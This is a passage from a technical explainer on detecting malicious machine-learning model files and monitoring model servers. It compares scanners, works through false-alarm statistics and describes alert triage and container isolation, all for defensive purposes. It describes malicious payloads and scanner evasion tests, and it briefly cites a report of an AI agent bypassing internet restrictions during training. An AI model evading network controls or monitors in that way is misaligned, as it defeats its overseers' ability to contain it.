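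The tool flagged 86 files, of which 14 were malicious. Nine of the 14 contained the same code, which opened a shell for someone at an outside address. The other five were less dangerous. Three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed a taunt. All 72 false alarms came from files that attached a socket to the machine's loopback address and closed it immediately, probably to test whether networking worked.

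In the 2024 results, 72 of the 86 alarms (84%) were false. Digregorio and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of only 0.4% when they ran ModelTracer on another set of files, but that rate is the share of harmless files that set off an alarm (1 of 254). Calculated the same way, the 2024 rate is similar, at about 0.6% (72 of 12,959).

Most of the alarms were false because malicious files are rare. Casey and colleagues found that about one file in 930 was malicious, so even a tool that wrongly flags only one harmless file in 180 will produce mostly false alarms. The same problem affects a live server, where attacks are also likely to be rare.

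To look for missed attacks, Casey and colleagues examined a random sample of 383 models and found nothing malicious. They concluded that the tool had missed none, but the sample is too small to support this. If 0.8% of the collection (about 100 models) had been malicious, a sample of that size would still have contained none of them about 5% of the time. In the later comparison, ModelTracer missed 38 of 80 malicious files.

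### ModelShield on 336 labelled files

Ali and Case tested ModelShield on a dataset published with PickleBall, a tool that restricts which functions a pickle file may call. The dataset labels 252 files as benign and 84 as malicious. ModelShield raised no false alarms and caught 47 of the malicious files, or 56%. The 37 misses had these causes:

| Cause | Files |
|---|---|
| The payload only printed text | 16 |
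| The payload needed a Python package that the test machine lacked | 5 |
| The payload was written for Windows | 4 |
| The payload wrote a harmless file, such as test.txt | 4 |
| The payload referred to a file that was missing from the model | 2 |
| The payload's code contained an error and crashed | 2 |
| The payload did something else harmless, such as opening a debugger | 3 |
| The file had no payload, so the label was wrong | 1 |

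After the researchers installed the missing packages and reran those five files, ModelShield detected all five, raising the total to 52 of 84, or 62%.

Ali and Case emphasise that ModelShield flagged every malicious sequence of system calls it observed. That is a fair defence of its detection rules, but an operator depends on the whole system. The five files that needed packages missing from the scanner's environment are the most worrying, because a production server might well have those packages and run the payload. The scanner's environment should therefore match the server's as closely as possible.

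The researchers ran six other tools on the same files. A tool's F1 score is high only if it catches most malicious files and most of its alarms are correct.

| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 88% |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 86% |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | 77% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 72% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 64% |
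| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | 40% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 1% |

PickleScan and ModelScan are static scanners, which look for dangerous functions in a file without running it, and both have a higher F1 than ModelShield. Ali and Case recommend using both static and runtime scanners. A static scanner can catch a payload that never runs during the test, while a runtime scanner can catch one that uses a function missing from the static scanner's list.

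Results like these depend heavily on how researchers set up each tool. Fickling caught only two malicious files in this test, partly because it couldn't read PyTorch's archive formats. When Digregorio and colleagues ran an earlier version on nearly the same files, it caught every malicious one but raised 96 false alarms. Fickling can also check a file while Python loads it, which may account for much of the difference.

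Ali and Case also tested 29 ways of evading scanners, and ModelShield detected all of them. Four were the TensorAbuse attacks. The other 25 didn't involve TensorFlow, and ModelAudit, the best of the static scanners, detected 19 of them. All 25 carried the same payload, which accessed a private key, and differed only in how they packaged or triggered it. The test is therefore good evidence that packaging doesn't stop ModelShield from detecting a payload, but weak evidence that it detects other kinds of harmful behaviour.

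### Why DynaHug flagged every file

DynaHug's result in that table looks very poor, but its developers report nearly perfect scores. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) evaluated it on more than 25,000 models in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*. Their best F1 was 0.9963, or about seven false alarms and missed malicious files combined for every 1,000 malicious files caught. They also report an F1 up to 44% higher than those of competing tools.

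DynaHug learns what is normal for one task at a time, such as text generation:

1. It downloads models that Hugging Face labels with that task, starting with the most popular, on the assumption that popular models are less likely to be malicious. An earlier draft, *DynaHug*, puts the number at about 2,000.
2. It loads each model in a container and records the system calls.
3. It notes which system calls occurred and how often.
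4. It trains a one-class support vector machine on these records. This is a program that draws a boundary around normal examples and treats anything outside it as anomalous.

In Ali and Case's test, DynaHug used a boundary learned from text-generation models. The 336 files included models for other tasks and from other libraries, and these models' system calls looked abnormal whether or not the models were malicious.

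The mismatch in tasks may not be the only cause. In a second test, DynaHug gave the same anomaly score to every file it could load, including a benign PyTorch model. Many one-class support vector machines give nearly constant scores to anything very far from their training examples. Different library versions on the test machine could have put every file that far from the training examples, whatever its task.

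The test therefore shows that a profile learned in one setting can fail badly in another, but not how well DynaHug works when trained for the right task on the right machine. An operator who runs one type of model on a stable server is closer to that intended use, but would probably have to retrain the profile after each major upgrade.

### Whether a payload that only prints text is malicious

Much of the disagreement about miss rates comes from a small group of files that run unwanted code but do no damage. A typical one prints a short message when a program loads it.

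Digregorio and colleagues don't count a file as malicious if it only prints a message or runs a harmless Python expression. They argue that an attack has to compromise the host, which printing a message doesn't do, and that running a harmless expression gives an attacker nothing that pickle doesn't already permit. They reclassified 18 such files as benign, along with one that crashes before its payload runs, one that compiles hostile code but never executes it, and one that calls a script missing from the dataset.

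The original labels mark these files as malicious. The argument for this is that there is no good reason for a model to print a stranger's message as it loads. Whoever wrote the file has shown that they can run code on the machine that loads it, and could replace the message with a command that deletes files.

RE-MOAT's score depends largely on which labels are used. Before the comparison, the team removed three Windows files, leaving 334, and corrected one wrong label. The corrected original labels classify 80 of the files as malicious, while the team's own labels classify 59 as malicious.

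| Tool | Missed, original labels (of 80) | Missed, team's labels (of 59) | False alarms, original labels (of 254) | False alarms, team's labels (of 275) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 38 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| ModelScan | 7 | 5 | 16 | 35 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 0 | 52 | 73 |

RE-MOAT misses 26.2% of the malicious files under the original labels and none under the new ones. The relabelling also worsens some competitors' results. PickleBall blocks all 21 disputed files, and these blocks count as correct detections under the original labels but as false alarms under the new ones.

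RE-MOAT's perfect score is partly circular, because the team defines an attack by its effects on the host, which are what RE-MOAT detects. But the team also reports results under a second definition and did not change its lists of expected actions to improve either set of results, so readers can use the definition that suits them.

ModelShield would also do better under the new labels. The 52 files it eventually caught are probably all among the 59, which would give it a detection rate of about 88%. The seven extra files that RE-MOAT caught probably include the four that write harmless files such as test.txt, because RE-MOAT flags any write that isn't on its list, whereas ModelShield checks for signs of harm.

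JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes an automatic check that clears false positives caused by security research. It also warns that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's scanner does not, or vice versa.

Before deployment, it makes sense to reject a model file that prints an unexplained message, because another copy is usually easy to find. On a live server, the message alone doesn't justify alerting staff. Test results should therefore list these files separately, so that an operator can count them when screening models before deployment and exclude them when monitoring a live server.

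### RE-MOAT on known exploits

Digregorio and colleagues also tested RE-MOAT on 31 demonstration attacks, and it detected all of them. Of these, 23 exploit eight published vulnerabilities, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch. Four use a weakness in Keras that was not yet public at the time, and the other four are the TensorAbuse attacks. To imitate attacks that nobody had seen before, the team either used vulnerable versions of the frameworks or switched off the relevant protections, and fixed the lists of expected actions beforehand.

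The sample of 31 attacks has limited variety, because all of them try to do some or all of the same four things as TensorAbuse and differ mainly in how they make the framework do them. Only nine act during inference. The result supports the claim that a monitor can work without advance knowledge of the vulnerability, but it is little evidence of how well one would detect attackers with other goals.

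### Scans of public models

The two largest tests used models uploaded to public platforms. Digregorio and colleagues collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and excluded about 12% because they needed extra packages. RE-MOAT loaded the remaining 77,974 and flagged 23. The team inspected all 23 by hand and confirmed that they were malicious, with payloads ranging from single commands to reverse shells.

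The team ran this test only during loading, so it provides no evidence about inference. The miss rate is also unknown, because the team doesn't report checking any of the files that RE-MOAT passed.

Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models: the 105,000 from Hugging Face described earlier, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. All 41 confirmed malicious models, including the 19 that ModelShield labelled as execution-phase detections, were on Hugging Face.

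ModelShield's rules initially missed one of the 41. Ali and Case asked the language model GPT-5.5 to review the traces of 10,000 models that the rules had classed as benign. It found one that ran a harmless system command through a hidden payload, and the researchers added a rule to cover it. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, including one that flagged a routine file search as an attack.

Most of the 41 don't look like serious attempts to harm anyone. At least 33 have "poc" (proof of concept), "bypass" or "rce" (remote code execution) in their names, and nine come from one account. When they were detected, 35 had no recorded downloads. Many were probably made by people testing scanners, so the 41 are not all independent attacks.

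The list contains only models that the ModelShield project found, which guarantees ModelShield's score of 41 out of 41 and also affects the comparison with static scanners. ModelScan detected 12 of the 41 and ModelAudit detected 38. ModelScan had a further disadvantage, since 11 of the repository names mention it and several of those models were evidently built to evade it.

Ali and Case therefore checked separately for malicious models that ModelShield had missed. They ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected the 565 flagged models by hand. Only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Two of the three it missed crashed before their payloads could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

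Five out of eight is 62.5%, but with so few cases the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 90%. The check also excludes any malicious model that every static scanner missed. It is more informative about the static scanners' false alarms, which made up 557 of their 565 flags.

After the main test, ModelShield scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models up to 19 August 2026 and detected 105 more malicious ones. That is about one in 2,100, compared with one in 2,600 in the main test.

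### What zero false alarms can establish

ModelShield's record of no false alarms in 252 benign files doesn't mean that its true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, and the files behave independently, the probability of seeing none is

(1 − *p*)²⁵²

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The test can therefore rule out rates above 1.2% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Dividing three by the number of files quickly gives nearly the same answer.

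A false-alarm rate of 1.2% would be a serious problem in a large scan. Among 105,000 Hugging Face models, it would produce about 1,240 false alarms alongside the 41 real detections, so only about one alarm in 31 would be correct. The true rate may be far lower, but 252 files are too few to establish that. Ali and Case report the confirmed detections from the large scan but not how many flags they had to discard.

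RE-MOAT's large scan provides much stronger evidence about the false-alarm rate. It raised no false alarms among nearly 78,000 files, so the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.004%, or one in 26,000. The team didn't have to inspect the unflagged files, because a file that raises no alarm can't be a false alarm. The estimate depends on the team's own judgement of the 23 flagged files, and it covers only loading.

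### Speed and overhead

ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds to scan a model, compared with 3.5 seconds for DynaHug, which only loads the model, and 2.3 seconds for ModelScan, which doesn't run it at all. ModelShield finishes 90% of its scans within 35.5 seconds. At its average speed, one copy can scan about 4,900 models a day, enough to have handled the later run on Hugging Face, which averaged about 2,100 a day. ModelShield's large test left out files over 5 gigabytes, and RE-MOAT's left out files over 16 gigabytes.

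RE-MOAT takes 0.1 to 2.3 seconds to set up, depending on the framework and phase. Tracing then adds from about 0.001 to 3.2 seconds. The delay during loading grows roughly in proportion to file size, because reading a larger file takes more system calls.

Three extra seconds hardly matter in a scan, but users would notice them in every answer from a live server. Digregorio and colleagues took these measurements on a laptop without using a GPU, and with a tracing method they don't recommend for live use. ModelShield's faster eBPF tracing would probably add less delay, but its published times are for the whole scan and don't separate out the time spent on tracing. Neither study measured how much a monitor slows down a server that is handling many requests at once.

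### From scanning files to watching a server

A scanner makes one decision about each file, but a live monitor keeps making decisions for as long as the server runs, so a false-alarm rate per file can't be converted directly into alarms per day. A server that receives 0.1 requests a second handles 8,640 a day. If each request carried the same risk of a false alarm as one scanned file, the server would raise about one false alarm every three days at RE-MOAT's upper limit of 0.004%, and about 100 a day at ModelShield's limit of 1.2%.

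Those figures only illustrate the range, because no one measured a rate per request. Real false alarms would also tend to repeat, since a harmless action that sets off the monitor once will probably do so whenever a similar request arrives, until the operator adds that action to the list.

Both tools would probably have higher false-alarm rates in production, because these tests did not include health probes, usage reports or dozens of simultaneous users.

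A live monitor is more likely than a scan to catch a payload that waits for a particular phrase or a set time. The artificial input in a scan is unlikely to contain the phrase, but one of thousands of real requests might. However, the payload then runs in production, so the monitor may raise its alarm only after the first data has left. Operators have good reason to use both, since a scan can stop a malicious file before it reaches the server and a monitor can catch what the scan missed.

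The tests also leave out several kinds of attack that matter on a live server. All four studies start with a malicious model file, so they provide no evidence about a clean model on a compromised server or an agent that misuses its tools. None of them measures GPU use. ModelShield has seven patterns for detecting cryptocurrency mining, but none of the 41 malicious models matched them. Neither the 29 evasion tests nor RE-MOAT's 31 attacks involved mining.

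None of the four studies tested the idle-window rule. Their tools load or run each model on command and then go straight to the next, so there is no idle time to examine. The closest evidence is still Cui and colleagues' preliminary test on personal computers, so the coverage figures given earlier remain untested.

An operator could run a basic test in a week or two. On a server that receives 0.1 requests a second, a harmless program could connect to an unlisted test address at 100 random, well-spaced times. If the traffic model is right, about 55 of these connections should fall within idle windows, and the monitor should flag all of those. Fewer than 45 flags or more than 65 would suggest that the traffic doesn't fit the traffic model or that the monitor isn't tracking requests correctly.

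The same test would give a first estimate of the false-alarm rate, but a short trial can't show that the rate is very low. Even if the monitor raises no false alarms in a week, the true rate could be as high as three a week.

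## Acting on an alert

A monitor that raises one false alert per server each week would give an operator with 500 servers more than 70 false alerts a day. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which alerts trigger an automatic response and which wait for a person. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that a training run that should have stopped automatically kept going until staff stopped it, about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

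### Four responses and the cost of a mistake

| Response | If the alert is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Someone may spend a few minutes on it | The attack continues until someone reads the entry |
| Block the connection | One connection fails, such as a usage report | The hostile code keeps running and may try another route |
| Pause the container | Open requests hang | The code stops and its memory survives, but other copies may be running the same code |
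| Stop the container | Open requests fail and the model has to load again | The evidence in memory disappears, and a restart may load the same payload |

Killing a process may not stop the action that triggered the kill. Tetragon, an eBPF security tool, can either make a system call return an error without running or send the process a signal that kills it (*Enforcement*, Tetragon documentation). Haesbaert, writing for Elastic, tested a kill signal on a program that opened a forbidden file. The program died, but the new file was still created, because the kernel handles such signals only after the system call has run. A kill triggered by a send call could likewise come too late to stop a password from being sent, and it would also end every open request on the server.

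Pausing a model server has side effects. If several containers share one model, pausing one soon stalls the others while they wait for its intermediate results. A paused server also can't answer health probes, so Kubernetes may restart it and destroy the memory the operator wanted to keep.

False alerts also tend to arrive together. Suppose an update turns usage reports back on across all 500 servers. If the monitor blocks connections, 500 reports fail and no user notices. If it stops containers, the whole service goes down, and each server sends another report when it restarts. An operator who automates stopping should therefore limit how many containers the system can stop per hour.

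### One compromise among 26,000 alerts

Suppose 500 containers each raise one false alert a week, or 26,000 a year. If one real compromise that year causes one alert, about one alert in 26,000 is real. Spending ten minutes on each alert would take more than 4,300 hours, or between two and three full-time jobs.

If the team has time for only half of the alerts and picks them at random, it has a 50% chance of never looking at the real one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts that get no decision, and treats a high rate as one sign of alert fatigue.

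The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alert | no attack)]

Because attacks are so rare, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, P(alert | no attack). Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alerts a day, and only about 2% of its alerts are real even if it catches both attacks.

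With one false alarm in 100,000 events, about 66% of alarms are real if the monitor catches every attack, and 58% are real if it catches only 70% of them. Missing 30% of attacks makes each alarm only slightly less likely to be real.

Based on studies of power stations and factories, Axelsson thought most operators would distrust an alarm that was wrong half the time, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security. Even an alarm that was wrong half the time could raise only one false alert a year across the 500 containers, or one per container every 500 years.

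The count of 26,000 is too pessimistic in one way, because a real compromise often causes more than one alert. A program that contacts an unlisted address every 15 minutes would cause five in about an hour. If false alerts were independent, some healthy container in the fleet would raise five in one day only about once every 12 years. In practice false alerts repeat, so the operator should group alerts by cause as well as by container. Changing one setting may then remove thousands of them.

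*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting for more alerts is effective against a program that keeps making outbound connections, but not against one that sends a private key once and exits.

### Requiring two signals

Suppose the operator also has a computing monitor that raises one false alert per container each week, and acts only if a container triggers both monitors within the same clock hour. A week has 168 hours. If the two kinds of false alert are independent, the expected number of false pairs in a year is

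500 × 8,760 × (1/168)² ≈ 155

That is about three a week. If the real compromise triggers both monitors in the same hour, one pair of alerts in 156 is real, about 168 times the rate for individual alerts (one in 26,000).

Requiring both unusual computing and unusual network traffic before raising an alert means missing more attacks. If each monitor catches 80% of compromises and their misses are independent, the rule catches only 64%. It would have missed the false LoRA weights described earlier entirely, because they sent out passwords without any notable computing. The operator should therefore log alerts from a single monitor and raise the most serious ones without waiting for the second signal.

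The calculation also assumes that the false alerts have separate causes, which isn't true when the request log is missing. Every ordinary answer then looks like computing without a request, and a connection that the operator expects only during a request, such as an image fetch, appears to happen in an idle window. Both monitors raise an alert, but the second alert adds no evidence because it has the same cause as the first.

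| Share of each monitor's false alerts that come from a shared cause | False pairs per year | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 1 in 156 |
| 1% | 412 | 1 in 413 |
| 5% | 1,440 | 1 in 1,441 |
| 20% | 5,300 | 1 in 5,301 |
| All | 26,000 | 1 in 26,001 |

Even a 5% overlap cuts the improvement from 168-fold to about 18-fold. It is therefore better to combine signals that rely on different records, such as an address that is not on any list and an unfamiliar process on the GPU, neither of which needs the request log. The monitor should raise a separate alert when the log stops and suspend the idle-window checks until the log resumes.

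### What to automate

An automatic response makes sense if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *L* the loss that the response would prevent and *C* the cost of responding to a false alert. The operator should respond if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

With an invented loss of $100,000, and assuming that each response would prevent all of it, the thresholds are roughly:

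| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Worthwhile if at least this share of alerts is real |
|---|---|---|
| Block one connection | $1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Have a person check for ten minutes | $10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stop the container | $50 | 1 in 2,000 |

If only one alert in 26,000 is real, blocking is the only worthwhile response. Checking every alert by hand would cost $260,000 a year to prevent a loss of $100,000. With two independent signals, blocking, checking by hand and stopping the container are all worthwhile, but stopping the container is not worthwhile if 20% of the false alerts share a cause. The loss is very hard to estimate, and an operator whose weights are worth many millions would investigate far more alerts.

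A connection to an unlisted address from a model server that needs no egress is the best candidate for automatic blocking. A mistaken block does almost no harm, while a delay of a few seconds could let a key leak. The operator can first test the rule in the monitoring mode described in Tetragon's *Enforcement Mode*, which applies a policy without its enforcement actions. A few weeks of records would show which legitimate connections the rule would have blocked.

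An automatic block also needs testing. Falco Talon, a program that responds to Falco's alerts, can create a network policy that blocks a pod's outbound traffic. But its *List of Actionners* gives the default range to leave open as 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every IPv4 address. Taken literally, this would let almost everything through, so the operator should set the range explicitly.

A person should investigate a modest rise in accelerator use. The mining program in the earlier example raised the GPU's average power by only about a fifth, and smaller batches or longer answers could do the same. There is no single connection to block, and pausing the server would interrupt real users. Waiting an hour for someone to look may give an intruder another hour of GPU time. The main risk of waiting is that an intruder who can run a mining program can probably do other things too, so the alert should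 be urgent if an unfamiliar GPU process or an unlisted connection appears at the same time.

Network errors are also weak evidence on their own. Splunk's *Ollama Abnormal Network Connectivity* is a detection rule for Ollama, a program for running language models locally. It triggers when a server logs more than three matching warnings, such as failed name lookups or refused connections, within five minutes. Splunk cautions that these errors "do not by themselves establish unauthorized access or reconnaissance", and lists firewall changes and network maintenance among the harmless causes. The rule also matches any warning that contains the word "failed", even if it is unrelated to the network.

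The errors are still worth recording, like any failed connection attempt. Splunk gives each match a risk score of 20 and doesn't create a finding for an analyst. A system can then add up the scores from several rules and alert an analyst only when the total is high enough. This is called risk-based alerting. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) examines it using a set of Falco alerts from a corporation. Adding scores has the same weakness as requiring two signals, because one network fault can trigger several rules.

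### An order for triage

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, advises against handling incidents in order of arrival. It recommends a quick review to confirm that an incident has happened and to estimate its urgency. For a model server, the following order puts the quickest checks first:

1. **Confirm the request record.** Check that the gateway was writing its log at the time and that the clocks agree. If many servers raised the same alert in the same minute, a gap in the log is a likely cause.
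2. **Identify the process.** Record its command line, its parent, its start time and the container's image digest. A shell that the serving process started is much more worrying than a connection by a known library.
3. **Check recent deployments and probes.** Look for an update, a model swap or a health probe just before the alert. A match doesn't clear the alert, because a malicious artefact also arrives through a deployment. The operator still has to find out what in the update caused the activity.
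4. **Compare the destination with the list.** Use the entries for that process and phase, and check which pod or service held the address at the time. Then search for other containers that contacted it.
5. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the logs to another machine, then capture the memory, the running processes and the open connections, and take a snapshot of the disk.
6. **Isolate the container.** Cut off its network access and revoke any credentials it could have used.

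Automatic captures may be too short for the fifth step. Falco Talon records network packets for five seconds by default. If a program makes an outbound connection every 15 minutes, a capture at a random moment has less than a 1% chance of including one.

If data is still leaving, the operator should cut the network before collecting evidence. AWS's *Incident response and forensics* uses that order for all isolated containers. Disconnecting a container leaves its memory intact, so little evidence is lost unless the hostile code reacts to the disconnection. Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* warns that an attacker who notices the investigation may delete data or destroy workloads, and suggests deleting the workload first if that risk is too high. If an automatic block is already stopping the traffic, the operator has more time to collect evidence unnoticed.

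### Isolating the container

Elastic's triage guide, which a language model drafted and people reviewed, suggests isolating a container by stopping it or disconnecting it from the network. Only disconnecting it preserves the contents of its memory.

On Kubernetes, the operator can prepare a policy that denies all traffic to and from any pod with a quarantine label. Isolating a pod then takes one command to add the label. Falco's developers argue for automating this step, since a person may take many minutes to respond, or longer on a weekend.

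Adding a quarantine label may not isolate a pod, because Kubernetes allows any connection that at least one of the pod's network policies permits. If the tool runner from the earlier example gets a quarantine label but keeps `app: tool-runner`, its old policy still allows it to reach the proxy and the model server. The operator has to remove the old label too. Fortinet, a security company, first removes the suspect pod from its deployment, the Kubernetes object that keeps a set number of copies running. The original pod remains available as evidence, but Kubernetes starts a replacement, which may load the same payload.

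When the attacker may control the node, AWS recommends using the cloud's own firewall, because a network policy may not work. The firewall affects every container on the node, so Google Cloud's instructions are to move the other containers off it before applying the firewall rules. Google Cloud's example rules block only TCP, so the operator should also block UDP, which most name lookups use.

NIST suggests automating some containment, including halting an infected container, but recommends that staff also be able to choose the action themselves. As a compromise, Falco Talon can be set to terminate a pod only if a minimum number or percentage of healthy copies exists. This protects the service from a burst of false alerts, but if every copy has loaded the same malicious artefact, the limit keeps some of them running. A person then has to decide whether to take the whole service offline.
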